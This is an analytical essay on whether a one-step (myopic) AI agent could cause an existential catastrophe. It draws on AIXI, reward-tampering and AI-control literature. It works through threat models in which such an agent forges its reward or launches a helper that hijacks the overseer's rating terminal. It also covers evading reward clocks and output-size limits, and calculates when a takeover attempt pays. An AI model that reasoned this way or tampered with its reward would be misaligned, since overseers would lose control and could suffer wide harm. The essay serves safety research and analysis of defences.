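# Can an AI that cares only about its next observation cause an existential catastrophe?

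## What it means to maximise only the next observation

A one-step agent chooses each action only for what it will receive immediately afterwards. Researchers also call such agents myopic. They matter to AI safety because the usual argument for existential risk from AI (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) starts from a system that plans far ahead. If the danger depends on long-term planning, short-sighted systems should be harmless, and some researchers have proposed building them on purpose. How much this would improve safety depends on the meaning of "short-sighted", which people apply to several quite different kinds of system.

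### The loop of action and observation

The basic picture comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies systems that learn from rewards. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a cycle. The agent outputs an action, the environment responds with an input, and the next cycle starts. Both the action and the input may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each cycle is one step, and the definition doesn't specify how long a step lasts.

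Hutter splits each input into an ordinary part, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Here, "observation" means the whole input, including the reward. Camera images have no inherent order from worse to better, so "maximising the next observation" has to mean maximising a score computed from it. Hutter writes the reward at step k as r(x_k), a function of the input x_k. An agent "cares about" a reward, in the sense used here, if that number is part of the sum it maximises, whether or not the agent has an inner life.

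The agent's score depends on the data the agent receives, regardless of what those data are supposed to measure. If the score is a thermometer reading, heating the room and holding a match under the thermometer both raise it.

### AIXI with a horizon of one

Hutter's AIXI is a model of a very capable agent with an adjustable horizon (the number of future rewards it counts), which makes it useful for asking what a very capable one-step agent would do. No computer can run AIXI, because it weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, but theorists use it to study what an agent would do with unlimited computation.

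Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, explain its choice rule in words. The agent looks at every possible future up to its horizon and adds up the reward in each. It weights each future by the simplicity of the programs that could produce it, then takes the action with the highest expected total. Their own formula numbers the steps so that a horizon of m covers m + 1 rewards. With m as the plain count of rewards, and e standing for an observation with its reward, the rule at step t reads:

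$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{e_{t+m-1}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m-1}\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m-1})\,=\,e_1\ldots e_{t+m-1}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that models one way the world might work, and U is a universal computer that runs it. A program counts only if, given the agent's actions as input, it prints exactly the observations received so far followed by the imagined future ones. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The expression in square brackets adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima on the left average over what the environment might do and pick the agent's best action at each later step.

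Now set m to 1:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t} r_t\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_t)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_t}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula no longer contains any maximum after the first, the sums over later observations, or any reward from r_{t+1} onwards. It includes no future actions, so the agent no longer works out its future replies.

The sum still includes every program that fits the whole history, so one-step AIXI predicts its next observation exactly as well as an AIXI with the same history and a horizon of a million steps. Many of these programs would output observations for years to come if run further, but the agent ignores that output because only the next observation counts towards its choice of action.

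Hutter gives this special case for an agent whose only input is a reward of 0 or 1. The agent takes the action most likely to bring a reward of 1. Hutter uses this rule for sequence prediction, where considering only the next reward is enough because each reward depends only on the latest guess.

### Why a short horizon looks safe

The standard argument that capable agents would seek power is often called instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent maximises, it can usually get more of it with more money, computing power and influence, and it usually gets none after it is switched off. So an agent that maximises its total reward over a long future has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it either goal. People control those resources and the off switch, so a capable enough agent would have a reason to take both from them.

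In this argument, power is an investment. A toy calculation (a reconstruction, with invented numbers) shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns r per step by doing its job. It could instead spend k steps gaining power, earning nothing during that time, and then earn a higher reward R at every later step. Over a horizon of m steps, gaining power yields more total reward if (m − k)R is greater than mr. With r = 0.5, R = 1 and k = 100, the agent needs a horizon of more than 200 steps. With m = 1 and k at least 1, the left side is never above zero, so gaining power never yields more reward. This result depends on k being at least 1. If one action could secure the higher reward within the same step, the horizon would not affect the comparison, and the argument that one-step agents are dangerous relies on this possibility.

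Hutter gives milder examples of the same failure to invest. A chess-playing agent that is rewarded only for winning, and counts only the next reward, has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. He adds that it would still play very badly if it got points for pieces during the game.

Hutter's other example has no opponent. An agent must find the lower of two hidden numbers, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Its score at each step is the number it picks, and lower is better. Suppose it picks the first and finds a 2. The second has an expected value of 2.5, so the one-step agent keeps picking the first forever. Checking the second number once would worsen its score by 0.5 on average at that step but improve it by 0.25 on average at every later step, so checking is worthwhile for an agent that expects at least three more picks afterwards. (The break-even point follows from Hutter's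 numbers by simple arithmetic.) An agent that won't accept a score half a point worse to learn something useful seems unlikely to spend months accumulating power.

An AI that maximises only its next observation also seems unlikely to be a very useful worker. Hutter makes the general point in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for any horizon, there is some task that only a longer one can solve.

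### Agents that only look short-sighted

A chess program that maximises its chance of winning the current game is short-sighted in a much weaker sense. It may ignore the next game, but it will give up its queen for a checkmate eight moves later. A game is an episode, a bounded series of steps whose rewards the agent adds up, and an agent that cares only about the current episode is episodically myopic. On step 7 of a ten-step game, it counts rewards 7 to 10, while a one-step agent counts only reward 7. Hutter shows that if episodes are completely independent, an agent with a long horizon picks the same actions as one that looks only to the end of the current episode. The limit starts to matter when actions in one episode can affect the next.

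An agent with a fixed deadline counts every reward up to the deadline and none after it. If the deadline is step 100, the agent counts 94 rewards at step 7, 93 at step 8, and one at step 100. At step 100 it behaves exactly like a one-step agent. Afterwards no reward matters to it, whereas a one-step agent always has a next reward to count.

A more treacherous case is an agent that looks one step ahead but scores what it finds there with a learned estimate of the long run. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI. AIXI searches through its possible future actions. Self-AIXI does no such search, and instead learns to predict its own behaviour and the rewards that would follow from it. At each step it takes the single action with the highest Q-value, which for a history h and an action a is

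$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+\gamma\,V(h')\,\big]$$

where V(h') is the value of everything that comes after the next observation, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast later rewards lose weight. One of the paper's remarks carries the heading "Self-AIXI does not optimize the future", which sounds like a confession of myopia. It means only that the agent need not search for its best future actions, because V already contains an estimate of where its current habits lead. Setting γ to zero would remove V and leave a real one-step agent. With γ above zero the agent is far-sighted, however shallow its search.

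The main theorem shows how far-sighted Self-AIXI is. Catt and colleagues prove that its expected performance converges to AIXI's, given an assumption about how Self-AIXI's learning behaves away from its usual actions. They conjecture that this assumption holds outside some exotic cases. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, say that they can drop the assumption and still show that the agent comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run. Anyone who inspected only the action-selection code, which maximises over a single step, could easily mistake a long-range planner for a myopic one.

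Myopic training reinforces each action only by its immediate reward, but this does not settle what the trained system maximises. A system that aims at immediate reward and one with a longer-term aim could act identically throughout training if both aims always favoured the same actions there. The training process would then not favour one system over the other. Which aims trained systems acquire is an empirical question that the formula for one-step AIXI cannot answer.

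### Preferences that change at every step

At step 1, a one-step agent cares about reward 1 and is indifferent to reward 2, but at step 2 it cares about reward 2. Two AI safety researchers, David Krueger and Rohin Shah, argued about whether an agent whose concerns keep changing like this is rational. Their exchange is in the comments under Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), a forum post on whether AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable.

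Krueger had offered the example of an AI with a horizon of a million years, which might be irrational in some sense and still pursue its goals very competently. Shah thought that such a system, if superintelligent, would be both rational and competently goal-directed. Krueger then asked about a horizon of 10^-8 seconds, or zero. With zero, Shah answered, the AI does nothing and is "basically a rock"; with 10^-8 seconds it was still rational and goal-directed, only with preferences he found weird. Krueger explained that by zero he had meant the myopic agents of reinforcement learning, which do act. Shah put this down to an off-by-one misunderstanding and gave them the same verdict. (If the reward that follows the current action counts as the first, these agents have a horizon of one.)

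Krueger's remaining objection was that researchers who work on AIXI treat the shifting preferences of its finite-horizon versions as a problem. But he and Shah had been picturing different agents. Shah had in mind an agent with a fixed deadline, which cares about the next five seconds, then after two seconds about the remaining three, and finally about nothing. Krueger meant one that always cares about the next five seconds. Shah agreed that this second agent has time-inconsistent preferences, and it seemed to him both less rational and less competently goal-directed.

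Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) supports Krueger's claim about the inconsistency. They call an agent time-consistent if it never changes its plans merely because time has passed, and prove that this holds exactly when the weights it puts on the remaining rewards stay in the same proportions from one step to the next. A fixed deadline meets this condition, which is why *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime. A window that moves forward with the agent fails it. Lattimore and Hutter don't treat a one-step window separately, but it fails their condition because the weight on reward 2 is zero at step 1 and one at step 2, and no rescaling turns zero into one.

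In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, inconsistency leaves an agent with no reward at all. The agent can stop and collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third. If the agent counts only the next two rewards, it always prefers to wait one more step and then collect. It has the same preference at the next step, so it never collects.

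A one-step agent in the same position would take the reward of 1/2 immediately, because waiting gives it no reward now. Its inconsistency is milder because it has no plan to abandon, since at step 1 it values every possible action at step 2 equally. Within a single step, it is an ordinary maximiser of expected reward, and Shah's concession does not cast doubt on its competence there. Whether it could cause a catastrophe depends on its competence in that single choice.

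Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent which expects to become short-sighted for a while may find it worthwhile to give up some reward now to restrict its later choices. A one-step agent's preferences also shift, but it would give up nothing for this, because it doesn't care what it does after the current step. It would sacrifice every later reward, and its own continued operation, for the smallest gain at the current step, so the threat of a later shutdown would not deter it.

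## The argument that a single action is enough

The possibility that a one-step agent could seize power in one move came up in an online discussion of a proposed AI design. The system would choose whichever action it expected its human overseer to rate most highly. A commenter objected that it looked a lot like AIXI with a horizon of one, and that it might learn that the best-rated action is to take over the terminal where the overseer enters the ratings and type in the maximum. The designer agreed that one-step AIXI has this flaw and thought the proposed system partly avoided it, but found a horizon of one much less worrying than a long one, because one-step AIXI will try to take over only if it can succeed within a single step.

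That reply is reassuring only if a takeover always requires the agent to act several times. One action could be enough if it started something else that carried out the remaining steps. Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* describes a scenario in which an advanced agent arranges for a computer to run a second agent, which gathers power and takes control of how the first agent gets its reward. Switching off the first agent then no longer helps, because the second keeps running. The essay defends an argument from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper that Cohen wrote with Michael Osborne and Marcus Hutter.

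Cohen makes this argument about agents that plan over the long term. His estimate of at least a 39% chance of existential catastrophe concerns them too, and he names myopia as one way to cast doubt on his assumptions. The argument about one-step agents combines his helper with the condition from the online discussion. It is a reconstruction, and it needs five premises:

1. The agent's model of its environment includes the outside world, and in particular the physical process that produces its reward.
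2. A step can last long enough for a takeover.
3. Some single output available to the agent would start a helper that secures the next observation.
4. Starting the helper brings a higher expected reward than doing the job.
5. The helper does vast and lasting harm.

If all five are true, the agent starts the helper and a catastrophe follows, even though the agent cares only about its next observation. The way engineers build and connect the system mostly determines how long a step lasts and how much one output can do. We assume for now that the step is long enough and that a suitable output exists.

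### What the agent would have to know

An agent has to work out from its history where its reward comes from, and more than one hypothesis will fit. Cohen's argument uses two of them. The task hypothesis is that reward comes from doing the task well. The recording hypothesis is that it comes from whatever physically records the reward, such as a memory cell in a computer. Both predict the same rewards until someone interferes with the memory cell, and only an agent that takes the recording hypothesis seriously has any reason to do that.

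Cohen accepts that some agents would give the recording hypothesis very little weight. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its whole history with a tiny world with just a board and a rule that winning brings reward. The recording hypothesis needs a longer program, because it has to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that stores the results. AIXI gives longer programs less weight. If this one is 100 bits longer, it starts with 2^-100 of the weight of the chessboard program. Both programs predict every ordinary game equally well, so more games never change that ratio. Such an agent would almost certainly leave the memory cell alone, whatever its horizon.

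Few commercially useful agents would operate in such a small world. Cohen points out that most economic work involves the real world, and he expects developers to build many advanced agents on top of ready-made models of it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one exception, but people had to notice that solving this narrow problem would be valuable. Cohen thinks that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would be better than people at spotting such problems, so its operators would gain little by confining it to one.

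The short horizon matters more for how the agent could find out which hypothesis is right. Cohen assumes an advanced agent can test the hypotheses without giving up much, but adds that myopia makes this doubtful, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. An experiment takes up all of a one-step agent's horizon.

Suppose, for illustration, that honest work gives a reward of 0.95 per step, successful tampering gives 1, and the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. To run a test, the agent gives up one step's reward. If the recording hypothesis is true, it can then tamper without losing any more reward and gain 0.05 at every later step. The test is worthwhile for an agent that expects more than 38 later steps, but never for a one-step agent.

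The agent would have to rely on evidence it already had, but that could be enough to tell the two hypotheses apart. It might have read the manual for its hardware. Or an overseer might once have typed 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the agent received 0.9, which would distinguish the hypotheses without an experiment. Without such evidence, the agent's doubt could hold it back. If it is 90% sure of the recording hypothesis, a takeover that would otherwise work 99% of the time has only an 89% chance of getting the agent what it wants.

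Designers might also try to remove the incentive to tamper. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with that function's inputs. A helper that controls the next observation tampers with the inputs. The paper presents design principles that together can stop both kinds of tampering from becoming instrumental goals, meaning goals an agent adopts because they help it get something else. Cohen objects that the paper's solution to input tampering works only in a known environment. For an agent acting in the real world, people would have to write a perfect model of that world by hand, which nobody can do.

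### When a takeover pays

The usual argument that an agent would tamper with its reward assumes that the agent cares about a long future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that adds up its expected rewards until the end of time has a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now, simply because it might be able to tamper later. It might even pursue its present rewards only to avoid suspicion, because it could get so much more after a takeover. This reasoning doesn't apply to a one-step agent, which benefits from tampering only if the reward is immediate.

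To see when it would, add a chance of failure to the earlier comparison between working and gaining power. Honest work still pays 0.95 per step. A takeover brings nothing for k steps and then 1 at every step after that. It succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt pays nothing at all. Over a horizon of H steps, the takeover has the higher expected reward if

$$p(H-k)>0.95H$$

If p is above 0.95, this means H must be greater than pk/(p − 0.95). With p = 0.99 and k = 10, H must be at least 248 steps. With k = 0, H appears on both sides and cancels. The takeover then has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 0.95, even if the agent counts only one reward.

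| Steps without reward (k) | Shortest horizon at which takeover pays, p = 0.96 | Shortest horizon at which takeover pays, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 97 | 25 |
| 10 | 961 | 248 |
| 100 | 9,601 | 2,476 |

So a short horizon gives a lot of protection if the takeover uses up even one step, and none if it doesn't.

The 95% chance of success required for a takeover attempt is high largely because of the assumption that a failed attempt earns no reward. Later punishment does not deter a one-step agent, so only penalties that arrive with its next reward can make failure worse for the agent.

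Suppose a failed attempt pays f instead of zero. For a one-step agent, the takeover then wins if

$$p>\frac{0.95-f}{1-f}$$

One output might do almost all of the job and also start the helper, so that a failed attempt still earns a reward of 0.94. The agent then needs only about a 17% chance of success to prefer the attempt. The short horizon makes the agent more reckless here, because an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps that expected to be shut down after a failure would still need a chance of about 95%. If it failed, it would lose 999 further rewards.

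Penalties can still deter tampering if they arrive within the step. If overseers reliably caught failed attempts in that time and responded with a reward of −9, the agent would need a 99.5% chance of success for tampering to be worthwhile. But if a successful tamperer could give itself a reward of 1,000 instead of 1, and failure earned a reward of zero, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would be enough.

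A one-step agent's recklessness helps the people in charge because the agent won't wait for a better chance to take over. Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability 0.96 now and 0.999 after another 100 steps. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps expects a total reward of 960 from acting now and about 994 from working honestly for 100 steps first, so it waits. A one-step agent acts now because the better opportunity lies outside its horizon. It might act even with a 17% chance, and would then usually fail. People would probably see clumsy attempts before a competent one, provided that they noticed the failures and that the first success was not a disaster.

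### Whether the agent would fear its helper

An agent that starts something more powerful than itself might regret it. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to. A more capable system may have different goals and will be better at achieving them, which is why people already fear advanced AI. In one of Salib's examples, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The first AI realises its mistake when the steel collector begins to take apart the first AI's hardware.

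Giving the new system the same goal does not solve the problem. Salib expects an AI's goals to refer to itself, because training usually rewards a system only for what that system does. An exact copy would then want to make the paper clips itself, and would compete with the original for metal. Training can also instil a goal that only resembles the intended one. The original might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor discovers that casting them is faster and learns to value that. The original would then regard a world full of cast clips as a failure.

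Salib concludes that an AI would probably understand these dangers before it could improve itself, and would hold off on doing so until it knew how to make a stronger system share its goals. He predicts that AI progress would pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs could decide.

Salib does not discuss horizons, but most of his reasons for an AI to be careful about building a stronger system depend on what that system does later. If a helper dismantles the one-step agent after the next reward has arrived, the agent loses nothing it was maximising. It also has no reason to prevent the helper's goals from drifting later, or to stop the helper from wasting every resource on Earth. Salib's paper-clip maker is careful about what it builds because it has a stake in the future. The one-step agent lacks this safeguard, which a more far-sighted system might have.

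Salib's worries do apply within the step itself. A plain copy of the agent would pursue the copy's next reward, which is useless to the original unless both receive their reward through the same channel. The agent therefore has to make the helper pursue the agent's reward, and the helper has to act before that reward is due. Doubts about either lower p. But this problem is much easier than the one Salib's AIs face, because the agent only needs the helper to do one thing by a deadline, and they don't have to agree about anything else.

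### What general claims about power leave open

A one-step agent could start a helper without seeking power in general. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds that the leading arguments do not establish that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Even if power is useful for many goals, an agent may not pursue it, or may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

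An ideal one-step agent cares only about its next observation, so moral scruples would not restrain it. Thorstad's doubts are a stronger objection to the claim that training would produce such an agent. He notes that language models understand a good deal about morality and seem much less likely than simple agents to exploit a badly specified goal.

Thorstad also examines a 2021 mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of an environment, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. In Thorstad's example, an agent can shut down permanently or enter a room on the left or the right, each of which leads to further states. If the agent looks far enough ahead, then across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, shutting down is best less often than entering the right-hand room.

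For a one-step agent, this advantage disappears. It compares only the three states it can reach immediately, and each of them has the highest reward in equally many of the shuffles. In one of Thorstad's reward assignments, shutdown has a reward of 1, the entrance to each room has a reward of 0, and a state further inside the right-hand room has a reward of 3. A far-sighted agent goes right, while a one-step agent shuts itself down. The argument from keeping options open therefore doesn't show that a one-step agent has a general motive to survive. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but only if their discount factor is close to 1, and a one-step agent's is zero.

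The argument for one-step takeover cannot rely on these results, but it also avoids one of Thorstad's objections to them, which is that we learn little about what any particular agent will do by counting shuffled reward functions. The one-step argument concerns an agent with a known aim, and it compares the expected reward from the job with the expected reward from the helper.

Thorstad's other test is whether designers could easily fix the problem. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' way of counting, most agents would tend to go there. A one-step agent would care only about the reward on arrival, not Dreamland's size, which suggests a simpler fix. Designers could add a "pass" action that always gives a reward of 0.9. If a task were so hard that honest work would bring a reward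 of only 0.3, the agent would pass unless a takeover had better than a 90% chance of success. Without the pass action, a 30% chance would be enough. Both figures assume that a failed takeover brings no reward. The drawback is that the agent would refuse every task on which it expected a reward below 0.9.

### What the helper does with its power

The argument is weakest where it moves from seizing a reward to causing a catastrophe. An agent that secures one reward has cheated its overseers, but it hasn't necessarily harmed anyone else. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors expect a much larger harm, in which a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for things like growing food. This makes sense for a long-term planner, because a little more energy could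 always make a long stream of future rewards slightly safer, but an agent seeking a single reward needs to protect it only until it arrives.

That protection could take little effort. Forging one number might require only a stolen password. Cohen says that to kill everyone, an AI would have to withstand people's attempts to shut it off, even with conventional weapons, and would therefore have to take over strategically important infrastructure. But the one-step agent's helper only has to avoid being stopped until the next observation, which it could do by going unnoticed.

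But the agent has no reason to limit the damage it does. Suppose a quiet forgery would work with probability 0.990, and seizing the power grid as well would raise this to 0.991. The agent would seize the grid, because it doesn't care about the harm to everyone else. If seizing the grid lowered the probability to 0.989, it would choose the forgery alone. Catastrophe therefore depends on whether the action most likely to secure the next reward is also hugely destructive.

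A helper with more resources can deal with more surprises, and people might discover a forgery and correct it before the reward arrives. But a large operation takes time, has more parts that can fail and attracts attention. For most rewards, especially those due soon, a quiet forgery seems more likely to succeed. That could change if overseers checked the reward so carefully that the agent could succeed only by disabling them.

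The helper might do most of its damage after the reward has arrived. Cohen expects an agent's scheme to survive the agent's own shutdown, because a helper that stopped whenever it lost contact with the agent would be needlessly fragile. This gives a long-term planner a reason to build a helper that lasts. A one-step agent needs the helper to survive only until the next reward and doesn't care what it does afterwards, so it would not accept even a slightly lower chance of reward to make the helper more durable or safer.

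Because the agent is indifferent to what its helper does after the next observation, it would build whichever helper is easiest to build. A simple instruction such as "keep this number at 1" has no end date. A helper that followed it could defend the number for years against people who wanted their computer back, and could have all the reasons its creator lacked for gathering resources. The one-step agent would then have created a long-term planner without having a long-term aim itself. Adding "stop after the next reward" would take a little extra effort and, at first sight, bring the agent no benefit.

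However, the agent has a reason to give the helper's goal an end date. A helper that wants to keep the number at 1 for as many years as possible might wait a month before acting, until people were less likely to catch it. That could serve the helper's goal, but the agent would miss its reward. A capable one-step agent would foresee this risk and prefer a helper that cared only about the next reward. Once that reward arrived, the helper would have no goal left. It might leave damage behind, but it would have no reason to fight people who tried to repair the damage.

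The agent might not have the time or ability to design its helper so carefully. If starting an existing AI system with open-ended goals were quicker, or if giving a helper an open-ended instruction were more likely to work in time, the agent would do that instead, regardless of the danger that followed.

A catastrophe could also happen before the reward arrives. If the surest way to protect the next observation were to kill everyone who might interfere with it, the deaths would be permanent even if the helper stopped a second later. The agent would prefer this only if killing people gave it better odds than hiding from them.

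## How long one step lasts and how much one action can do

The definition of a one-step agent doesn't limit how long its takeover may last. A step ends when the next observation arrives, so an action that delays the observation lengthens the step. Two of the five premises are that a step can last long enough and that a single output can start a suitable helper. Whether they hold therefore depends on engineering details, such as what ends a step and what the agent's outputs connect to.

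### Delaying the next observation

The commenter who compared the proposed design with one-step AIXI gave an example of such a delay. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed the design, calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In the example, Arthur's action starts a network attack that immediately disables the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings, or cuts its connection to Arthur. The attack then takes as long as it needs to gain control of the terminal, and enters the top rating. Arthur receives nothing in the meantime, so only one step passes, even if the attack takes a year.

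A slow takeover can get around a short horizon by holding back the next observation. The short horizon seemed protective because slow takeovers use up steps without reward, but no steps pass while the observation is held back. The helper can also keep trying during that time. Suppose it has a 5% chance of seizing the terminal in any given week. If the link stays cut for 59 weeks, its chance of success is just over 95%, which is enough to beat honest work with a reward of 0.95. Penalties also become less effective, because a helper that controls the link can block them.

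However, people would not leave a broken terminal alone for 59 weeks. They would repair the connection or restart the agent, and either could end the step early with a poor reward. The helper would have to stop them for the whole period, so it could no longer rely on going unnoticed. It would need power over people, and a takeover of that kind is much more likely to do lasting harm than a forgery that nobody notices.

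As the commenter pointed out, the outcome depends on what the agent has learned to treat as a step. Suppose every rating so far has arrived exactly one minute after the action. The agent might have learned to predict the next reward it receives, whenever that arrives. Cutting the link then only postpones the reward, and the attack can be worthwhile. But the agent might instead have learned to predict the reward due after one minute, which fits its history equally well. In that case, it loses the reward by cutting the link unless the attack succeeds within the minute.

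One-step AIXI predicts its next reward, whenever it arrives, because its formula counts observations and has no term for time. A program that models a century of events before it prints the next observation gets no less weight because of the delay. But a program that never prints another observation adds nothing to the sum, so AIXI treats the permanent loss of its link like a reward of zero.

Christiano's design has no deadline either. Actions are numbered in order, and Hugh can enter a rating for any earlier action whenever he likes. A helper could therefore seize the terminal ten years later and still fill in the rating for the action that started it. Christiano accepts that a clever enough Arthur would learn that approval means whatever Hugh enters retroactively. He argues that Arthur would still not try to manipulate the ratings, but his reasons concern how approval works rather than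 time.

### Putting the reward on a clock

The obvious repair is to fix the length of the step. In a reconstruction of how this would work, each reward is due one minute after the action. If no rating has arrived by then, the agent receives a reward of zero, and later ratings don't count. A helper with a 5% chance of success per week has only about one chance in 200,000 of succeeding within the minute, so the slow attack is no longer worthwhile.

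A fast attack might still fit within a one-minute step. Software that already has access to the terminal can forge a rating in milliseconds.

The helper could also attack the clock. If it can stop the clock within a minute, it can then take as long as it likes with the terminal. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) argue that whatever enforces a restriction on an agent is part of the agent's environment, so the agent might be able to disable it. In their example, the makers of a powerful robot draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside, but the robot could rub out the chalk. A clock that runs as a program on the same network as the terminal might be about as easy to remove as the chalk. A hardware timer with no network connection would be much harder to stop, and the helper would have only one minute to do it.

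The default also has to be the worst possible reward. If ratings run from −1 to 1 and the default is zero, an agent that expects −0.5 for honest work would get more reward by cutting the link. Even a well-chosen default makes the agent avoid actions that take people a long time to judge. Suppose zero is both the default and the lowest rating. Hugh would rate one action 0.9 but miss the deadline a fifth of the time, and he would rate another 0.8 and always meet the deadline. The better action has an expected reward of only 0.72, so the agent chooses the worse one.

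The agent must also learn that late ratings don't count. If no rating has ever been late, its history contains no evidence of this. Hugh could provide some by deliberately missing a few deadlines and entering a high rating afterwards. A single case would be enough to exclude every program that predicted the late rating as the next reward from one-step AIXI's sum. We can't be sure the same would happen in a trained neural network, because nobody can list the hypotheses it is weighing and rule out the wrong ones.

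Finally, the clock has to allow enough time for people to judge the work. A minute may be enough for a paragraph of text, but not for a scientific experiment. If the reward is due after a year, the helper with a 5% chance of success per week again has a 93% chance of succeeding.

### How much fits into one output

Christiano replied to the commenter that designers can make actions too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. If Arthur can only choose between two options, a one-step takeover requires one of them to be a successful attack. Christiano suggested building larger choices out of small ones. If Arthur's output is a string of bits, for example, each bit can count as an action with its own expected rating, so a choice among 1,024 options becomes ten choices between 0 and 1. He conceded that the problem returns if people use such a system to evaluate whole plans, but he thought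 it would be easier to handle because they could watch a plan unfold and take other precautions.

Information theory gives a measure of how small an action is. An output of n symbols, each chosen from V possibilities, carries at most

$$C=n\log_2 V$$

bits. A yes/no answer carries 1 bit, and a choice from a list of 32 answers carries 5. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to about 16,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes. That is a tiny file, but it has room for a short computer program or a persuasive letter.

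The number of possible outputs grows much faster than the number of bits. People can read 32 possible answers before they allow an AI to give any of them, but they can't check all 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens.

This creates a problem for one proposal to regulate AI. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that individual actions are harmless under normal conditions, because people can easily identify harmful ones and exclude them during development. He thinks the existential risk comes from sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions, and he would limit how many steps an AI may take autonomously. In the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take T actions in a row if sequences of up to T − 1 actions are known to have very low risk.

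That rule rests on the premise that single actions are safe, which would be false if a one-step takeover were possible. Osogami's claim is plausible for the actions he gives as examples, which range from uttering a word to moving a robotic arm, but the rule doesn't limit the size of an action. A limit of 100 steps allows 100 bits of output if each action is a yes or no, and about 1.7 million bits if each is a 1,000-token answer. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still get more output by making each action bigger.

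Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose limiting the size of an AI's answers instead. An Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that it may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward by escaping, and that, without restrictions, at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth" Oracle can choose only from a list of permitted answers. To make the list, its designers estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only shorter messages.

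Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the Oracle to care only about the reward for its next output, which makes it a one-step agent. Neither this restriction nor the limit on output length is enough by itself. A one-step Oracle with unlimited output could put everything it needed into one long message, and an Oracle that cared about later rewards too could spread the same message over many short answers.

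Their design doesn't need short steps. In one of their examples, the Oracle names the company whose shares will do best over the next week and receives its reward when the week ends. If the list has 500 companies, the step lasts a week but the output carries only 9 bits.

### Small outputs with large effects

Estimating K is the difficult part. Capacity measures how much information an output can add to the world, but it doesn't limit how the world responds. A one-bit signal can empty an office building if someone has already installed a fire alarm and told everyone what to do when it rings.

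The share-picking Oracle could have a large effect with its 9 bits. If investors trust it, they may buy shares in the company it names and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions like this one, where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it. They recommend questions for which publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

Kovarik and colleagues examine an argument with the premise that restrictions on what an agent can do will fail by default if the agent is powerful enough. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle could rub out the chalk, persuade a person outside the circle to carry out its instructions, or use some of its own parts to build a second robot, which nobody has told to stay inside.

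A one-step agent's output can set existing people and software to work without containing their skills. Osogami notes that AI agents can already write and run code and use outside tools. An instruction of 30 tokens to such an agent carries at most about 500 bits, but it could start hours of work. K therefore seems to get smaller as the tools within reach get better. For example, a message that is too short to be dangerous when its reader has only a telephone might be long enough when the reader has a capable AI agent.

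Some small action spaces may still be safe. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether their argument's conclusion is true, and they consider agents with unlimited optimisation power. Their premise is that the real world offers many ways around restrictions, but a particular restriction might block them all. If an agent can send only "yes" or "no", and neither signal triggers anything that could affect its reward, greater intelligence won't give it any other way to act.

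A calculation that gives the agent an action called "start the helper" cannot show that a real system offers such an action. That depends on the system's interface. Kovarik and colleagues make a related complaint about models in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm".

### Three interfaces compared

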